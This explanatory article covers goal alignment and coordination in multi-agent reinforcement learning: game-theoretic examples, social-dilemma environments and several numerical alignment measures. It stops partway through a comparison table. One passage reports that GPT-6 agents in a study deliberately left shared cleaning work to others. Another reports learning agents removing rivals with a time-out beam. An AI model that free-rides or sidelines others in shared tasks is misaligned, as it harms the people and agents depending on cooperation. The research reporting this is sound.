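# Goal alignment and coordination in multi-agent reinforcement learning

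## Games with several learning agents, and what it means for their goals to align

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is anything that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response, such as the controller of a warehouse robot, a trading program, or a player in a video game. Each agent's success is measured by a number called its reward, which usually depends on what the other agents do. The agents' rewards may favour the same outcomes, partly different ones, or opposite ones. The field takes its learning methods from reinforcement learning and its models of interaction from game theory.

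Agents can share a goal and still work together badly, or have different goals and work together well. Goal alignment is the degree to which the agents' objectives favour the same outcomes. Coordination is how well their actions fit together, whatever their goals, as when they divide work or avoid collisions. Group performance is the total or average reward of all agents. Each can change while the others stay the same, as a few very small games show.

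### From one learner to a Markov game

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment at each time step and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, which is one complete run from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less, so with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The agent learns by trying actions, observing the results, and adjusting its policy to increase the expected return.

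*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a Mars rover to show how strongly the best policy depends on the exact objective. The rover can return to base down a steep slope, with an even chance of destroying itself, or by a longer route with milder risks. Changing only the discount factor γ, which sets the weight on future rewards, changes the best policy from the long route at γ = 0.95 to the slope at γ = 0.5.

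With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Each agent i has its own set of actions and its own reward function Rᵢ. At every step, all agents act at once, and their choices form a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The next state s′ follows with probability T(s′ | s, a), and agent i receives Rᵢ(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and joint action, not on earlier history. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent learning, and one with a single state and a single step is a payoff table. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats such a table as a one-step environment in which a separate learner picks each part of the action and the reward is a list with one entry per learner.

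In most applications no agent sees the whole state. A partially observable Markov game models this by adding, for each agent, a function that determines what that agent observes, such as the squares around it on a grid or its own cards. A good policy has to use the history of observations, because something the agent saw earlier may still matter after it has left the field of view. Partial observation makes the problem far harder even when the agents have the same goal. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compares the worst cases for teams with one shared reward. Finding the best joint policy takes time polynomial in the size of the system if every agent sees the full state, but essentially doubly exponential time if each agent sees only its own part.

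A solution is also harder to define than for a single learner, because each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies. A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected return while the other agents' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others. In symbols, Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where Uᵢ is agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ is the other agents' policies. One can test a candidate by freezing all policies but one and training the remaining agent alone. If that agent's return rises, the candidate was not an equilibrium.

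John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite payoff table has at least one equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own alone. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the general problem of finding one belongs to a complexity class for which nobody expects an efficient universal algorithm. A game can also have several equilibria, and an equilibrium can be bad for every agent.

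### How several agents learn at once

In independent learning, each agent can use any single-agent method to learn from its own experience, treating the other agents as part of the environment. Because the others are also learning, that environment keeps changing, and an action that once worked may later fail. Existing proofs that such learners converge cover only restricted kinds of game. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, proved convergence for agents whose states evolve separately and who are linked only through their rewards. The underlying game must also be a potential game, in which a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its own policy. Under a further condition on how fast old observations lose their relevance, agents that see only their own actions and observations reach an approximate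 Nash equilibrium without communicating.

Independent learning can work better in practice than theory suggests. Albrecht and colleagues compared independent learners with a single central learner on a grid where two agents had to collect two items, one of which required both agents. Both methods found the best joint policy, but the independent learners found it sooner because each had only 6 actions to explore, while the central learner had 36 combinations of actions.

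Centralized training uses all agents' information during learning, after which each agent acts on its own observations. It suits cases where training happens in a simulator. These methods commonly use a critic, a network that estimates the expected return from a situation. During training, the critic sees every agent's observations and helps improve the policies, which each see only their own agent's observations. The critic is no longer needed once training ends. Amato describes this family of methods as the most common. Keeping a central controller at run time as well would require constant communication, and the number of joint actions it must choose from grows quickly with the number of agents. Three robots with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and five have 7,776. A central controller also needs a single reward to maximise. Agents that all receive the same reward already have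 one, but if their rewards differ, somebody has to decide how to combine them.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's action caused a reward. Suppose three robots try to pick up an item, two succeed by working together, and all three receive a reward of 1. Learning then reinforces the third robot's useless attempt as well as the successful ones. Albrecht and colleagues point out that rewarding only the two successful robots would not remove the difficulty, since each would still have to learn that its partner mattered and the third robot did not, but shared rewards make the problem worse. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, warn that a team reward can produce "lazy" agents, which contribute little because they receive the reward anyway. Remedies are designed to isolate each agent's contribution.

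### From common payoffs to pure opposition

Games range from common-payoff to zero-sum, depending on how the agents' rewards are related. In a common-payoff game, every agent receives the same reward, so Rᵢ = Rⱼ for all pairs. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero; with two agents, one's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess. Mixed-motive games fall between the two, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict, and the degree of agreement can be graded numerically.

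Much of the research on cooperation has studied common-payoff games, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* that mixed motives are more widespread in real situations. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) designed the collection of more than 50 multi-agent environments in *Melting Pot 2.0* to reflect this. It includes games with fully shared and fully opposed incentives, but a clear majority of its test scenarios have mixed incentives.

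A task's place on this range depends as much on how the designer rewards the agents as on the task itself. If every item-gathering robot earns a point whenever any robot collects something, their goals coincide. If only the collectors earn the point, the same robots on the same grid have reason to race each other to the light items, but they still need one another for the heavy ones.

The small payoff tables below illustrate the consequences. In each table, agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 chooses the column, and each cell gives agent 1's payoff followed by agent 2's. The simplest example is a pure coordination game.

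| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The two agents can fail to coordinate even though they have identical goals. If each chooses between A and B by tossing a coin, they mismatch half the time and earn 5 on average instead of 10. Tossing coins is even an equilibrium, because neither action is better than the other against a partner who chooses at random. The agents lack a convention for which action to choose, and aligning their goals further couldn't supply one, since their goals are already the same.

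In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both agents get their highest payoff when both hunt stag, but hunting hare together is also an equilibrium, with a total payoff of 6 instead of 8. The risk of hunting stag alone can keep them from the better equilibrium. If the other agent hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare always yields 3, so stag is better only when p exceeds 3/4. Learners that begin by acting at random start from p = 1/2, where stag yields an average of 2 and hare yields 3. Each therefore shifts toward hare, which lowers the other's expected payoff from stag. Albrecht and colleagues describe this feedback loop for a version in which two hare hunters get 2 each. The pull toward hare is stronger here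 because hare always yields 3.

In the prisoner's dilemma the conflict is real. Here, cooperating costs the actor 1 and gives the other agent 5.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| Defect | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting raises an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other agent does, from 4 to 5 if the other cooperates and from −1 to 0 if it defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, with a total payoff of 0, although mutual cooperation would give a total of 8. Each agent does best by defecting while the other cooperates, which is the worst outcome for the other.

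Repeating the game can sustain cooperation because each agent can respond to the other's defection, even though the payoffs in each round are as opposed as before. Suppose the agents play repeatedly, discount future payoffs by γ per round, and one of them plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other agent's last move. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 4 + 4γ + 4γ² + … = 4/(1 − γ), while constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 0 afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when 4/(1 − γ) ≥ 5, that is, when γ ≥ 1/5. The same threshold applies to alternating between defection and cooperation. When γ meets this threshold, two agents that both play tit-for-tat are in equilibrium and cooperate in every round.

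Results known as folk theorems generalise the point. If agents care enough about the future, any feasible set of returns that gives each agent at least the minimum the others could hold it to can arise in some equilibrium. The theorems don't guarantee that learners will reach a cooperative equilibrium, since permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and learners may reach neither. Albrecht and colleagues cite an analysis of an idealised independent learner whose behaviour in games like the prisoner's dilemma can change chaotically without ever converging, yet still earn it more on average than the single-round equilibrium would.

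Social dilemmas are mixed-motive games in which each agent can gain by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. Definitions differ on which games qualify. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) accept either greed or fear as a reason for defecting. Greed applies when exploiting cooperators yields more than joining them, and fear applies when defecting yields more than being the only one to cooperate. The stag hunt qualifies through fear alone. Willis and colleagues also require that every switch to cooperation raise the total payoff. A stag hunt fails this test if two agents hunting hare get a total of 6, but only 3 when one of them switches to stag. The prisoner's dilemma meets both definitions.

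### Goals that agents choose for themselves

So far, each agent's goal has been part of the game, defined by a reward function that stays the same from one episode to the next. A goal-conditioned agent can instead pursue many goals, each with its own reward function, and its policy takes the current goal as an input alongside its observations. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil et al., 2022) gives the example of a household robot that should be rewarded for turning on the oven if its task is to cook, but penalized if its task is to leave the house safe for the weekend. A supervisor may assign the goal at the start of an episode, or the agent may choose it itself, in which case it is called autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "end").

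Alignment between such agents is a property of an episode more than of their design. Nisioti and colleagues describe two agents in a room with several doors. Each door opens only when the agents bring two matching keys, and an agent can carry only one key. The agents may have the same repertoire of goals and the same kind of reward, and still head for different doors in a given episode. If they choose independently among ten equally likely doors, they agree in one episode out of ten on average. Nisioti and colleagues therefore measure goal alignment as the percentage of training episodes in which both agents pursue the same cooperative goal. This measure differs from the agreement between two fixed reward functions, and neither can be inferred from a high value of the other.

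### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

A payoff table reduces cooperation to a single choice. In a Markov game, an agent has to learn how to cooperate over hundreds of moves, and it can cooperate to varying degrees. Two grid worlds have become standard for studying social dilemmas as Markov games. In both, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks.

In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard some distance from a river. Waste builds up in the river and slows the apples' growth, and past a threshold (40% pollution in the version that Willis and colleagues used) none grow. Agents can clean the river, but they get no reward for cleaning and have less time to pick apples. In the original version by Hughes and colleagues, each episode starts with the waste just over the threshold, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. This is a public goods dilemma because an agent that cleans gives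 up time it could spend picking apples to provide something that everyone shares. It is also a coordination problem, because even a team with perfectly aligned goals would have to settle who cleans and who picks. If every agent only cleaned, the team would collect no apples.

In Commons Harvest, by contrast, cooperation means holding back. Apples grow in patches, and picked apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. Once agents strip a patch bare, it never recovers. The agent that takes the last apple gets the whole benefit, but everyone loses the future growth. Willis and colleagues trained self-interested agents in this environment while raising their number step by step from one to seven. With two to four agents, the agents kept the patches productive in all five training runs. With five or more, they quickly ate everything and the total reward collapsed. Willis and colleagues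 attribute this to each agent's share of the damage shrinking as the group grows, until overpicking becomes worthwhile for the individual agent.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether both environments are social dilemmas. In Clean Up, they forced some agents to defect by removing their ability to clean. In Harvest, they forced some agents to cooperate by barring them from picking apples where apples were sparse. They then plotted what one more cooperator or defector would earn against the number of other agents cooperating. In both games, the curves had the shape required for a social dilemma.

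A group of agents can still score well in these worlds without learning restraint. In many versions, agents can fire a beam that fines another agent or removes it from play for a while. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes an earlier finding about Harvest, in which agents ruinously overpicked the apples, then learned to remove rivals with the time-out beam. Group performance recovered because the few agents still in play could live off the apples that regrew.

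The rules also vary, so scores from different studies are seldom directly comparable. Hughes and colleagues used five agents, each seeing 15 by 15 squares. Willis and colleagues used seven agents and episodes of 2,000 steps. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) runs seven agents in Commons Harvest for 1,000 steps and, in its main experiments, lets them see the whole map. Some variants alter the dilemma itself. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes one in which the apples lie in rooms that a single agent can defend, which removes much of the danger that others will overharvest, and another in which it takes two agents to defend a room.

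*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current AI models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, in open-ended versions of both environments, and none fully resolved either dilemma. In the Clean Up version, Claude Opus 5.5 and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and kept their returns high. Both GPT-6 models cleaned less in later trials and earned less; after a successful trial, some agents explicitly decided to leave the cleaning to others.

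## Measuring how far agents' goals agree

In a mixed-motive game, a designer often wants to measure how far the agents' objectives agree. The same game can get the top score on one measure and a middling score on another, because the measures compare different things. Reward correlation compares two agents' rewards across many outcomes. Factoredness compares an agent's reward with the team's reward when only that agent changes its behaviour. A score proposed by Vanessa Kosoy rates one agent's choice by its effect on another agent's payoff. Other measures deal with agents that act on people's behalf and with large populations. Unlike all of these, the self-interest level measures how much reward sharing would remove a conflict.

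### Correlation between rewards

Two agents' rewards correlate positively if the outcomes that pay one agent more than its average also tend to pay the other more than its average. For agents i and j, the correlation is

ρᵢⱼ = (E[RᵢRⱼ] − E[Rᵢ]E[Rⱼ]) / √(Var(Rᵢ) Var(Rⱼ)),

where E is the average and Var the variance over some distribution of states and joint actions. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, makes that distribution part of the definition. The value is +1 in a common-payoff game and −1 in a two-agent zero-sum game, as long as the rewards vary at all. It stays the same if a designer adds a constant to one agent's reward or multiplies it by a positive number.

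If all four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma above are equally likely, each agent earns 2 on average. Row by row in the table, agent 1's rewards differ from that average by 2, −3, 3 and −2, and agent 2's by 2, 3, −3 and −2. The products of these differences add up to −10, and the squares of either agent's differences add up to 26, so the correlation is −10/26, or about −0.38. In the stag hunt, again with equally likely outcomes, each agent earns 2.5 on average, and the four products (2.25, −1.25, −1.25 and 0.25) add up to 0, so the correlation is 0.

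If only the two matching outcomes occur, in which both agents make the same choice, the agents' rewards are always equal and their correlation is +1 in either game. If only the mismatched outcomes occur, the correlation is −1 in both games. Each game's payoff table is the same in both cases, so a correlation means very little unless the distribution of outcomes is reported with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the agents match in a fraction q of cases, with the two matching outcomes equally likely and the two mismatched outcomes equally likely, the correlation is (13q − 9)/(9 − 5q), which is positive when q exceeds 9/13, or about 69%.

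This matters when researchers compute the correlation from recorded play. If both agents cooperate with the same probability and choose independently, the correlation in this dilemma is −0.38 whatever that probability is. It rises only if their choices depend on each other, for instance because both react to the same signal. Two agents that always matched, sometimes both cooperating and sometimes both defecting, would show a correlation of +1, although each could still gain 1 by defecting. The correlation would then reflect their coordination, not their goals. Researchers can avoid this problem by evaluating the rewards on a set of states and actions fixed before training. This also avoids the undefined correlation that results when both agents learn to defect every time and their rewards stop varying. For constant objectives, Farzulla recommends a measure of distance instead.

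A correlation of 0 is hard to interpret even with a sensible distribution. The correlation is 0 both in the stag hunt, where the agents need each other, and for two robots in separate rooms that cannot affect each other. It can also be close to 0 in a severe dilemma. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by b. The correlation over equally likely outcomes is then −2b/(b² + 1). Raising b from 5 to 1,000 moves it from −0.38 to −0.002, because each agent's reward now depends almost entirely on what the other does. Yet each agent still does better by defecting, and if both defect, each gets 999 less than if both had cooperated.

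*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) applies the measure to shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that a designer adds to guide learning. It correlates each pair of agents' shaping rewards over all time steps of an episode, then averages over the pairs, so the distribution depends on what the agents did in that episode. The paper also measures payoff imbalance, which ranges from 0 when all agents collect equal amounts of shaping reward towards 1 when a few agents collect nearly all of it. Perfectly correlated rewards can still be unequal. If one of two agents always gets a tenth of what the other gets, their correlation is +1, but the imbalance is 9/11, or about 0.82.

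Experimenters who try to vary alignment also have to check that it varied as intended. Farzulla describes two failures in one series of experiments. One procedure for generating preferences used only non-negative mixing weights, so the correlation never fell below zero, whatever the nominal setting. Another was meant to produce opposed targets but clipped many of them to the same edge of the feasible range, which removed much of the intended opposition.

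### How negative the correlation can get in a group

Two agents can be perfectly opposed, but in a larger group, not every pair can be. If agents 1 and 3 each lose whenever agent 2 gains and gain whenever agent 2 loses, then agents 1 and 3 gain and lose together.

The exact limit follows from the fact that a variance cannot be negative. Rescale each of n agents' rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the rescaled rewards is n + n(n − 1)ρ, since each of the n rewards contributes 1 and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ. Setting this to be at least zero gives

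ρ ≥ −1/(n − 1).

If every pair of agents' rewards has the same correlation, that correlation can't go below −1/2 for three agents or −1/3 for four. Four equally fast robots racing for a single item reach the limit of −1/3 if the winner gets 1 and the others get 0. Farzulla notes that arguments about what happens near −1 therefore don't apply to an experiment with four equally correlated agents.

The same proof covers the average of unequal correlations, which affects how to interpret the averaged measure in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*. With eleven agents, the lowest possible average is −0.1, so a value that looks like near-independence is the strongest conflict possible on this measure. The average also doesn't show which agents are opposed to each other. Four robots in two rival teams of two, with identical rewards within a team and opposite rewards across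 teams, have an average correlation of −1/3, the same as four robots racing each other. A designer would handle these cases quite differently, so the correlation of every pair is worth reporting alongside the average.

### Factoredness

Correlation compares outcomes that may differ in every agent's action. A learning agent, however, controls only its own action, and what matters for the team is whether the changes that benefit this agent also benefit everyone. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, measure this with the degree of factoredness. Let gᵢ be agent i's reward, G the team's reward and z the current state, including what the agents are doing. Consider every alternative z′ that differs from z only in agent i's part. The degree of factoredness at z is the fraction of these alternatives for which

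(gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)) (G(z) − G(z′)) > 0,

meaning that both rewards rise or both fall. An agent that receives the team's reward as its own has a factoredness of 1. Ties need separate treatment, because a change that leaves either reward as it was makes the product zero and counts as disagreement under the strict formula.

If the team's reward is the total payoff, factoredness is 0 at every outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, because switching from cooperation to defection always raises the agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the total by 4. In the stag hunt, factoredness is 1 at every outcome, because a switch always moves the agent's payoff and the total in the same direction. If the partner hunts stag, switching from stag to hare lowers the agent's payoff from 4 to 3 and the total from 8 to 3. If the partner hunts hare, the same switch raises the agent's payoff from 0 to 3 and the total from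 3 to 6. By this measure, the stag hunters are perfectly aligned with the team, even though their rewards had a correlation of 0. They can still get stuck hunting hare, because both must switch at once to do better, and factoredness considers only one agent's switch at a time.

Factoredness also does not measure the size of the changes. If an agent's reward agrees with the team's on 99 of 100 alternatives, its factoredness is 0.99. But the remaining alternative may be the one that gives the agent its highest reward while greatly reducing the team's, and a capable learner will find it.

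Agogino and Tumer measure learnability as well as factoredness. Learnability is the change in an agent's reward caused by its own action divided by the change caused by the other agents' actions. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent's own choice changes its reward by 1 and the other agent's choice changes it by 5, so learnability is 0.2. Low learnability makes credit assignment harder. Giving every agent the team's reward ensures full factoredness, but learnability falls as the team grows. Rewarding each agent only for what it would have achieved alone removes the other agents' influence on its reward but may encourage actions that hurt the team.

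*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an earlier work on the same ideas, shows that an agent's reward generally can't have both perfect factoredness and perfect learnability. In its example, the team's reward is the product of two agents' numbers, so agent 1 should raise its number when agent 2's is positive and lower it when agent 2's is negative. A reward that depends only on agent 1's number can't encourage both.

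To test the two measures, Agogino and Tumer simulated thirty rovers moving about a plane to observe points of interest. The team got credit only for the closest observation of each point. A rover rewarded for its own observations regardless of the others has an incentive to crowd around a valuable point that a teammate already covers. They recorded the states that rovers visited while acting at random, computed both measures there, and plotted them by how close the rover was to points of interest and to other rovers. For rovers rewarded only for their own observations, the plot contained a region in which their reward and the team's moved together less often than chance. In the harder version of the task, where the points moved every episode, screening rewards this way took about a hundredth of the time needed to choose a good one by simulation. The screening also covered the difference reward,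 which subtracts what the team would have received without the agent. In a later article, *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, Agogino and Tumer still call final performance the best indicator of whether a reward suits its task.

### Rating a choice by what it does for the other agent

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, posed the open question of how to convert any two-player payoff table into a number on a scale from constant-sum to common-payoff games. Turner had already considered correlation but had three objections to it. Correlation is symmetric, although player A may be well disposed toward player B even if B is not well disposed toward A. It doesn't depend on how rationally the players act, whereas Turner thought alignment should reflect what actually happens to each player. It also weights all outcomes equally, including ones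 that no sensible player would bring about.

Turner illustrated the last objection with a table in which one outcome is zero-sum but both players have strictly better choices. The correlation in that table is still about 0.93, so the example only weakly supports the objection. Larger numbers in the table illustrate it better.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Down | −9, 9 | −10, 10 |

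Up is better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and Right is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. They therefore get 2 each, the highest total in the table, but the correlation over all four outcomes is −0.99 because of the bottom row. Weighting outcomes by how often they occur would answer this objection, but the measure would then also depend on how the agents behave.

The symmetry of correlation is harder to fix. For example, suppose two robots share a corridor. Robot B can clear the floor, which earns 1 for itself and 1 for robot A. Robot A can park in the middle, which earns 1 for itself and reduces B's reward by 1. If all four combinations of these choices are equally likely, the correlation between their rewards is 0. This single value doesn't show that B helps A by pursuing its own reward, while A hurts B by doing the same.

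Vanessa Kosoy answered Turner's question with a score that runs in one direction at a time. Let A play strategy α and B play strategy β, either of which may involve chance, and let u_A be A's payoff. B's alignment with A is

(E[u_A | α, β] − min E[u_A | α, β′]) / (max E[u_A | α, β′] − min E[u_A | α, β′]),

where the minimum and maximum run over every strategy β′ that B could have played against α. The score is 0 if B made the worst available choice for A and 1 if B made the best one. In the corridor, a selfish B scores 1 toward A, while a selfish A scores 0 toward B.

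In the prisoner's dilemma, if A cooperates, it gets 4 when B cooperates and −1 when B defects. If A defects, it gets 5 when B cooperates and 0 when B defects. Either way, B scores 1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting, and p for cooperating with probability p. In the repeated game, no strategy gives a tit-for-tat player more than steady cooperation does. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other, so each scores 1 toward the other, even though each round has the payoffs that gave a correlation of −0.38.

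Turner accepted the answer, but another participant in the discussion objected that it rates an action rather than a goal. The participant argued that an outcome can be good or bad for A, whereas alignment is a property of agents and their incentives. The formula doesn't include B's payoff, so a chess player who loses on purpose scores 1, even though chess is zero-sum. Turner saw this independence from B's payoff as a strength, since people and programs don't always pursue their payoffs competently. But the objection is decisive for anyone trying to separate goals from behaviour, because a rival forced into a helpful move gets the same score as an agent that wants to help A.

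Assuming that B plays its own best response makes the score depend on B's goal again. The score is then 1 in a pure coordination game once A has settled on an action, and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. But it becomes 0/0 when B's choice has no effect on A's payoff. This happens in the stag hunt if A hunts hare, because A gets 3 whatever B does. It also happens in matching pennies, a zero-sum game, at the equilibrium where both players choose heads or tails at random. For such equilibria, Kosoy proposes letting B choose after seeing A's move. When B truly cannot affect A, Kosoy would leave the score undefined, since anything B does is then both the best and the worst it could do for A.

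### Alignment and capability in delegation games

A low score on any of these measures could mean that an agent has the wrong goal or that it is bad at achieving its goal. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, set out to separate the two. In a delegation game, each person (the principal) hands all decisions to one machine (the agent), and the agents play a game among themselves. In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but sharing a road reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway and 2 by the beach. A car might take a road that its passenger dislikes, which is a failure of control, or both cars might take the motorway and get stuck in traffic, which is a failure of cooperation. Sourbut and colleagues split both kinds of failure into an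 alignment part and a capability part, which gives four measures.

Individual alignment compares the utilities of a principal and its agent, after shifting and rescaling each so that only preferences matter. It equals 1 minus half the distance between the two rescaled utilities, so it is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. The definition leaves the method of rescaling partly open. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract each utility's mean over all outcomes and divide the result by its ordinary Euclidean length. With that choice, the measure is the reward correlation ρ on another scale, 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2), so a correlation of 0 becomes an individual alignment of 0.29.

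Individual capability measures how well an agent responds to the other agents, judged by its own payoff. It is 0 if the agent picks the worst available response and 1 if it picks the best. The calculation resembles Kosoy's score, which uses the other agent's payoff instead.

Collective alignment measures how close each agent's utility is to the group's average utility, giving agents with larger stakes more weight. For two agents with equal stakes and the Euclidean rescaling, it is again 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2). Large differences in stakes can distort it. Two agents with exactly opposite preferences have a collective alignment of 0 if their stakes are equal, but 0.64 if one agent's rewards are nine times as large as the other's. The group average then nearly matches the preferences of the agent with larger rewards, and the other agent's preferences get little weight. Collective alignment is therefore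 meaningful only if the designer can justify comparing the agents' rewards on one scale.

The table sets these results side by side for the three games, counting all outcomes equally and fixing A's choice in advance.

| Game | Reward correlation | Factoredness | Kosoy's score if B is selfish | Collective alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 1 | 1 if A hunts stag, undefined if A hunts hare | 0.29 |
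| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Collective capability measures how far the group's average payoff rises from its level in the worst equilibrium toward the highest possible. If the agents are individually competent, hunting hare together in the stag hunt gives a collective capability of 0, and hunting stag together gives 1. In the pure coordination game, tossing coins is the worst equilibrium, so settling on a convention raises collective capability from 0 to 1. The measure doesn't depend on how the agents coordinate, whether by communication, norms or binding commitments.

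Several of the theorems concern what alignment cannot guarantee. Even if every agent wants exactly what its principal wants and responds perfectly to the others, the group can lose almost all of its possible payoff in the only equilibrium. In the dilemma with b = 1,000, for example, mutual defection yields 0 each instead of 999. Such a loss can occur even when collective alignment is arbitrarily close to 1, as the traveller's dilemma shows. In this game, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. If they name the same number, both receive it. With all outcomes equally likely, their payoffs have a correlation of about 0.99, since both want high numbers. But each player does better by naming 1 less than the other, down to the only equilibrium, where both name 2 and receive 2 instead of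 100.

Collective alignment limits the gap between the best achievable average payoff and the ideal one, in which every player gets its favourite outcome at the same time. The gap is at most (1 − collective alignment) times a constant that depends on the size of the stakes. For the two cars, the ideal average is 6 and the achievable maximum is 4. This is only an upper limit, so the gap can be small even when alignment is low. In the stag hunt, collective alignment is only 0.29, but there is no gap because both hunters have the same favourite outcome.

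The main theorem bounds how far the principals' average payoff can fall short of its maximum. The bound is the sum of the misalignment between principals and agents, the loss from individual mistakes, the loss from incomplete cooperation, and a remainder. The remainder disappears if the agents are perfectly aligned with each other or if they all rescale their principals' stakes by the same factor. If the factors differ, even perfectly faithful and capable agents may favour the principal whose agent has the largest rewards. In ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning the agents have no separate principals, and the theorem only rearranges the definition of collective capability. That capability is computed from the payoff the group achieved, so it can't independently explain that payoff.

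Sourbut and colleagues checked the results on random games with about ten outcomes. They held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. The pattern persisted in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser. Random payoff tables lack the structure of a task like Clean Up, so the relative importance of the measures may not carry over. In a second experiment, the researchers estimated all four measures from samples of play in 100 random games. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved.

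### A misalignment score for populations

All the measures so far start from payoffs, but when agents include people or organisations, an analyst may know only roughly what each one wants. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues adapt a model of public controversy to this case in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024). They divide the agents' interests into problem areas, with at most one goal per agent in each. The analyst assigns every pair of goals a probability of conflict, from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). The misalignment score for an area is the chance that two agents drawn at random hold conflicting goals.

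If k mutually exclusive goals are equally common in a large population, the misalignment score approaches (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 for two goals and 3/4 for four. Kierans and colleagues present this as the upper limit, but an exactly even split in a small group scores higher, and two agents with opposed goals score 1. The score still measures conflict in large groups better than average correlation does. For two completely opposed camps of fifty agents each, the average correlation is −0.01 and the misalignment score is 0.51.

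Agents may also care about some areas more than others, so each agent has a weight between 0 and 1 for every area. The conflict between two agents is multiplied by the square root of the product of their weights. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a shop, its customer and its recommender system. For groceries, all three pairs of goals have a conflict of 0.1, and the weights are 0.8 for the customer, 0.9 for the shop and 1 for the recommender. The weighted conflicts are about 0.085, 0.089 and 0.095, and their average, 0.09, is the score for groceries. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying while the recommender tries to maximise the value of each purchase, so their goals have a conflict of 0.9. The score for household goods is 0.42, and the mean over both areas is 0.26.

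That overall figure hides the contrast between areas, and the problem gets worse with more areas. Kierans and colleagues also compare self-driving cars and pedestrians over eight areas, each a kind of traffic event. With equal numbers of cars and pedestrians and total conflict between them, the paper's weights give a score of about 0.35 for collisions with pedestrians, but the mean over all eight areas is only about 0.11 because most of the other events have low weights. Anyone using the score for a safety decision should report it for each area.

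The analyst also has to choose the goals and conflict values, and the wording of the goals can decide the result. Identical goals have a conflict of 0 by definition. Two robots that both want to use the only charger therefore count as aligned if the analyst records the goal as "use the charger", but as opposed if the goals are "robot 1 uses the charger" and "robot 2 uses the charger". When the reward functions are known, these choices are unnecessary and correlation is the safer starting point. The model also leaves out goals that actively support each other and differences in power. It describes only one moment, though repeating the calculation gives a series over time. For agents that choose new goals each episode, the share of episodes in which they have a common goal, used by Nisioti and colleagues, is a more direct measure.

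The following table compares the alignment measures.

| Measure | Input it needs | Symmetric? | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation | Two agents' rewards over a stated distribution of states and actions | Yes | Recorded play mixes goals with coordination; a value near 0 can hide a severe dilemma |
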